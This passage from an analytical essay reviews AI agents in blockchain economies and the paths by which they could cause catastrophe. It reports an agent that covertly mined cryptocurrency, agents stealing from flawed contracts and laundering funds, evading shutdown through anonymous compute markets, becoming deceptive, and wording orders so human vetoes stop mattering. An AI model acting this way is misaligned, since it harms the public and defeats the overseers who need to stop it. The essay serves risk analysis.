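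The scheme depends on the AI model because simple code could not interpret the news. The model's operator can make it refuse to help with crimes, but a question about a balloon looks harmless, so the model would probably need the contract's code as well to recognize the crime. Criminals could also set up an oracle service that never refuses.

### From a crime to a catastrophe

A pyramid scheme is a crime but not a catastrophe. To cause a catastrophe, an agent would have to:

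1. pursue a harmful aim,
2. get a large amount of money,
3. keep others from freezing it,
4. go on running after people try to shut it down,
5. turn the money into harm on a very large scale.

The aim is the easiest part, because a criminal can supply it. There is also a little evidence that agents seek money unprompted. Marino and Juels mention an agent under development at Alibaba that, without being told to, opened hidden network connections and began mining cryptocurrency (earning coins with computing power). They argue that this tendency could be common, since money helps with almost any goal.

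Fifteen businesses in Andon Labs' test lost money, which suggests that agents are not yet good at earning it honestly. They seem better at stealing it. The agents that Xiao and colleagues tested took up to $4.6 million in simulated money from flawed contracts. If a server that can run a capable AI model costs $16 an hour to rent, or about $140,000 a year, one theft of $4.6 million would pay for about 33 servers for a year. An agent could therefore afford to keep running long before it had enough money to threaten a country.

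Keeping the money is harder, because exchanges can refuse to change stolen tokens into dollars and issuers such as Circle can freeze them. Marino and Juels acknowledge these controls but expect agents to learn to avoid them as human thieves already do, for example by using exchanges with lax identity checks or services that mix many users' deposits. However, a larger theft gives more people a reason to trace the money, so an agent that keeps its thefts small enough to hide may not get enough money to cause a catastrophe.

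If an agent uses a model that runs on the developer's servers, the developer can cut it off. An agent with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, could copy itself to another server, but that server's owner can unplug it.

*The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes removing much of this dependence. Owners of powerful computers would list them on a blockchain, and agents would bid for time on them from their own wallets. The agents would also negotiate with electricity producers and pay for everything from their earnings, with no human handling the money. Xu presents this as a way for agents to become economic equals of people. People would still own the machines, but an owner who rents to thousands of anonymous wallets has little reason to ask what any one rental is used for. Some hardware also hides a program from the owner of the computer that runs it. Developers offer this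 to protect privacy and prevent tampering, but it would also help a harmful agent.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that an agent could turn money into harm on a very large scale. North Korean hackers have stolen billions of dollars' worth of cryptocurrency, and United Nations investigators have linked such thefts to the country's weapons programmes, so stolen cryptocurrency can pay for something very dangerous. But North Korea already has territory, factories and an army, while an agent would have to hire or deceive people to get anything similar. An agent that could attack a power grid through the grid's computers would need fewer people, but it would also need less money, so its hacking ability would matter more than its money.

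Marino and Juels list three opposing views themselves, and call many of them reasonable:

- The four properties have gaps. Exchanges can identify customers, stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens, public records help investigators, some contracts have an off switch, and Ethereum's operators reversed the theft from The DAO.
- Fears about AI mistakes, misuse and misalignment may be overblown, or better training may solve these problems.
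- The harms may be familiar blockchain crimes that an AI now commits instead of a person.

Marino and Juels answer the last objection by arguing that agents can work at a much larger scale than people, make their own kinds of mistakes, and pursue intermediate goals that nobody gave them. That is a good reason to expect more crime, but it doesn't show the crimes would be of a new kind. They also claim that these harms don't arise when agents use ordinary money. This seems too strong, because criminals launder money through banks too, and agents already have bank accounts and debit cards. A blockchain mainly makes a harmful agent slower and more expensive to stop.

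### The production web

In the best-known story of a catastrophe without a rogue agent, ordinary competition does the damage. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, calls it the production web. It has four steps:

1. Companies let software manage their staff and negotiate their deals, and companies that refuse fall behind.
2. The automated companies trade more and more with each other, until they need nothing from companies that people run.
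3. Their software aims at production, and less and less of what they produce benefits people.
4. People realise this only when they depend on the companies too much to stop them.

Eventually the companies use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

Critch tells several versions of the story. They differ in whether software replaces managers or engineers first, and in whether companies abandon banks for digital currencies because banks are too slow, or the banks automate too. All end the same way because competition drives them. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person stops to look in a shop window, the others keep walking and that person catches up. Similarly, shutting down or repairing one company would not help much, because another would take its place.

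In the fastest version, which uses smart contracts, a fictional company releases a currency called GasCoin and free software for creating DAOs that negotiate deals and take a share of the profits. Within 150 days the DAOs have deals with almost every major company. They hire about 100,000 carpenters to build free homes, so hardly anyone objects. By the second year they are covering the Earth with factories that build more factories.

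Real adoption has been slower than in Critch's story, and most of the sellers that Ling and colleagues found in the x402 catalogue had earned less than $10. This doesn't refute the story, because its agents are far more capable than today's and Critch takes no position on the exact speed. But the DAOs need carpenters, mining companies and manufacturers to cooperate for many months, and any of these could refuse.

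### Would competition push people out?

Competition rewards automation in some markets. A share trader who approves each order by hand can't compete with a program that trades in milliseconds. In other markets the advantage is small or absent, as the struggling café in Stockholm shows.

A common worry is that companies that spend money on people will lose to companies that reinvest everything. The effect may be fairly small. Suppose two automated companies start at the same size and earn the same return on each dollar they reinvest. One reinvests all its profits and the other gives 5% to people. When the first has grown to 100 times its original size, the second has grown to:

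100^0.95 ≈ 79 times its original size

The generous company is still about four-fifths as large as its rival. But suppose it instead reinvests everything and waits for people to approve its decisions, and the delays halve its growth rate. It then grows to only:

100^0.5 = 10 times its original size

Competing companies may therefore still find it easy to support people but much harder to consult them. How much harder depends on how a company organises its reviews and what else takes up its time. Sending 1% of decisions to a person takes much less time than sending all of them, and review adds little delay if most of a company's time goes into building or shipping things.

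It is less clear why the companies would stop serving people. If each company's software obeys its owners, the owners can tell it to protect the water supply. One possible explanation is that competition leads boards to stop overseeing their software. A board might meet with its software every week to discuss what it has been doing, then cancel the meetings because a rival did so and grew faster. Every board might prefer that all of them kept meeting, but competitors who agree to slow down may break the laws against cartels. After some years, no board knows enough to give useful instructions.

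This explains how owners could lose track of their companies, but not why nobody would stop the software. Either the software would have to resist control, as in the story of the harmful agent, or the people who could order it to stop would have to be unwilling. Critch's version with automated banks relies mainly on unwillingness. In it, countries that regulate strictly fall behind those that don't, and by the end a shutdown would mean a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

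A public blockchain records every payment, and Ling and colleagues used those records to trace who had funded thousands of wallets. This conflicts with Critch's expectation that digital currencies will leave governments without a paper trail. Governments could still lose access to such records if companies moved to private systems.

### Losing influence without noticing

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this argument from companies to culture and government. It argues that these systems serve people both because people influence them directly, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because the systems depend on human labour. A government that depends on workers for taxes and on soldiers for protection has to keep both reasonably content. If AI does the work and automated companies pay the taxes, the government has less need to keep people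 content.

When people lose influence in one area, they can also lose it in another as a result. For example, a rich automated company could pay for lobbying and advertising that win it favourable laws, which could make it richer. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* stresses that people could lose their influence even if developers prevent AI systems from seeking power or scheming.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. People are relatively disempowered when their share of wealth and influence shrinks, even if they live better than they do now, and absolutely disempowered when they can no longer get what they need. Relative disempowerment could lead to absolute disempowerment. Suppose a family's income doubles, but automated companies bid so much for land and electricity that the family's rent and bills quadruple. The family is worse off, although the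 economy produces more than ever.

Unsupervised contracts would be only a small part of this process. They would remove the need for a person to approve a purchase or a payment, and that approval is one of many points where an institution still needs somebody's consent.

Several replies accept the danger but disagree about what people could do. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a future government to one that lives on oil money and has little need to please its citizens, and recommends taxing the use of AI early, before governments lose their reason to care. The comparison is useful but too simple. The paper's examples of poverty include Saudi Arabia, where most citizens are not poor but have little say in how the country is run. Norway also has a lot of oil and has remained a strong democracy, probably partly because its institutions existed before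 it found oil. Norway's case supports acting early, but also shows that governments don't automatically abandon their citizens when they find another source of income.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a form of company for AI agents, answers that people would keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI even if such companies grew rich. The state could tax the companies and give the money to people who lost their jobs. This is a good answer as long as elections still decide what governments do, but Kulveit and colleagues worry that elections might not.

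Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios treat technology as if it develops by itself while society heads for disaster without serious opposition. Feedback in these scenarios only makes things worse, but in history people have also organised, resisted and changed how they used inventions. Jedlička therefore expects conflict, reversals and differences between countries, and thinks fear of advanced AI could disrupt society before the AI does.

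Some companies already resist automated trade. Amazon sued a company whose agent shopped on its site, banks block payments they can't check, and shipping lines hesitated to join a platform that a rival had helped to build. But these companies were protecting their own business, and they may welcome agents once the terms suit them. The European Commission has proposed deleting its own rule on stopping smart contracts, which shows that governments can loosen controls before anything has gone wrong. Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but no good reason to assume that people would win the conflict.

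### Failures of the whole market

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) sorts the failures of groups of agents into three kinds. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal get in each other's way, as when a team places a food order before reading everyone's requests. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate where cooperation would help. In collusion, agents cooperate when they shouldn't, like vending machines that fix prices. None of these requires a faulty agent, so testing agents one at a time can miss all three.

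Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors, including selection pressures, which favour behaviour that is rewarded, and networks that spread errors. The production web depends heavily on selection, but the evidence for what markets would select is mixed. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) cites a simulated economy in which 31.4% of agents became deceptive during crises and gained wealth 234% faster than honest ones. Ruan's employer, a foundation developing a blockchain to govern agents, has an interest in such results. In Andon Labs' vending simulation, by contrast, the model with the highest score never lied.

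In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) examine how to design markets where agents trade with each other. They call a set of these markets a sandbox economy, and ask whether somebody planned it and how easily money and shocks pass between it and the human economy. They expect the present course to produce an unplanned economy that is very open to the human one. A crash among agents could then quickly affect people's savings and jobs.

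x402 fits this description fairly well, since anyone can join and USDC can be exchanged for dollars. Closing the border would protect people, but an agent with money that works only inside a sandbox can't buy detergent. A partial border, such as a daily limit on what can leave, would keep some of the protection and still allow ordinary purchases.

Tomašev and colleagues also suggest giving each person's agent the same starting budget in auctions for scarce resources, so that people with better agents or more money don't always win. This could work for booking time on a shared computer. It would be much harder in a market for food or housing, where people have very different amounts of real money and sellers can trade elsewhere.

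### Which limits would weaken?

Both routes currently run into practical limits, and several of them could weaken as more companies use agents:

| Limit today | What could weaken it |
|---|---|
| People own the computers and power supplies that agents need | Markets that rent computing power to anonymous wallets |
| Exchanges and stablecoin issuers can refuse service | More sellers who accept tokens directly, so that agents rarely need an exchange |
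| People make, move and repair most physical goods | Cheaper robots and automated factories |
| Agents' payments are small | Wider use, especially for large orders |
| Staff can do an agent's work by hand | Years without practice |
| Governments can ban or tax automated companies | Dependence on the companies' goods and taxes |

Wider use could strengthen some limits. If agents' payments grow, tax offices, banks and insurers will have more reason to watch them. Circle's power to freeze wallets would also matter more.

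Human skill may be the limit that is easiest to lose without noticing. A company learns immediately when an exchange closes its account, but it may discover only in an emergency that its staff no longer know how to order flour. It could check this safely by switching off its purchasing agents for one day a year.

### Losing money, supplies or control

A very large financial loss is the most likely of these disasters, because automatic systems have already caused one. TerraUSD was a stablecoin without enough dollars behind it. A program let anyone exchange one TerraUSD for a dollar's worth of newly created Luna, another token. Each exchange created 0.0125 Luna when Luna's price was $80, but 100 Luna when the price was one cent. In May 2022, holders lost confidence and rushed to make the exchange. The new Luna drove Luna's price down, so each further exchange created more of it. Within about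 a week, both tokens had lost nearly all their value, roughly $40 billion in total.

That is more than 700 times the total Hodge counted in x402 payments, yet the damage stayed mostly among cryptocurrency investors and lenders. To harm the wider economy, a failure would have to reach banks, pension funds or wages. A run on a large stablecoin could do that, because its issuer might have to sell a lot of government debt quickly. Either an agent or a rumour could start such a run or speed it up.

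A lasting supply failure needs less money but more bad luck. Many suppliers would have to fail together, since shops can otherwise buy elsewhere, and the failure would have to last longer than the goods in stock. If staff can handle some of the orders by hand, a shop runs out after:

days of stock ÷ (1 − share of normal supply that staff can maintain)

A shop with three days of stock and no manual ordering runs out after three days. If staff can maintain 40% of its usual supply, the stock lasts five days, and if they can maintain 80%, it lasts fifteen. UNFI needed about eight days to start shipping from most of its warehouses again. After eight days, only the shop at 80% would still have stock, provided customers had not begun to hoard. A loss of human skill could therefore turn a brief fault into a serious shortage.

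Suppliers might fail together if they all used the same model, payment company or cloud service. Such a failure can be hard to notice. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* points out that agents with the same weakness can all make the same mistake with high confidence, which looks to a person watching them like agreement between several independent checks. The resulting delay in starting repairs prolongs the shortage. Even so, a software fault leaves farms, trucks and warehouses intact. A shortage would last months only if people couldn't restore even a simple way of ordering, perhaps because the same event had also cut off electricity or communications.

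Loss of human control would require much more than unsupervised contracts. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment: people lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation, and they have no realistic way to regain it. A company that lets agents do all its buying meets neither condition if its managers can replace the agents or change their goals. A whole society would meet both only if automated companies could produce and defend what they need without human help, or if governments were permanently unable or unwilling to act against them.

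Competition might not be necessary. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a single agent that correctly aims to serve people's welfare could still leave them with authority in name only, because a human veto can get in the way of that aim. For example, an agent that buys food for a chain of cafés might learn that managers reject some good orders, and start describing its orders so that nobody ever rejects one, leaving the managers with a veto that no longer changes anything.

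*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a process that involves many agents and has no single defining event. This makes it hard to choose when to intervene, and a permanent loss is hard to recognise as it happens. People have already given up control of some individual contracts, such as Tornado Cash's main ones, which nobody can alter. This does limited damage as long as people can stop using such a contract and get what they need elsewhere, but it would be far more dangerous if a country's food or electricity depended on one.
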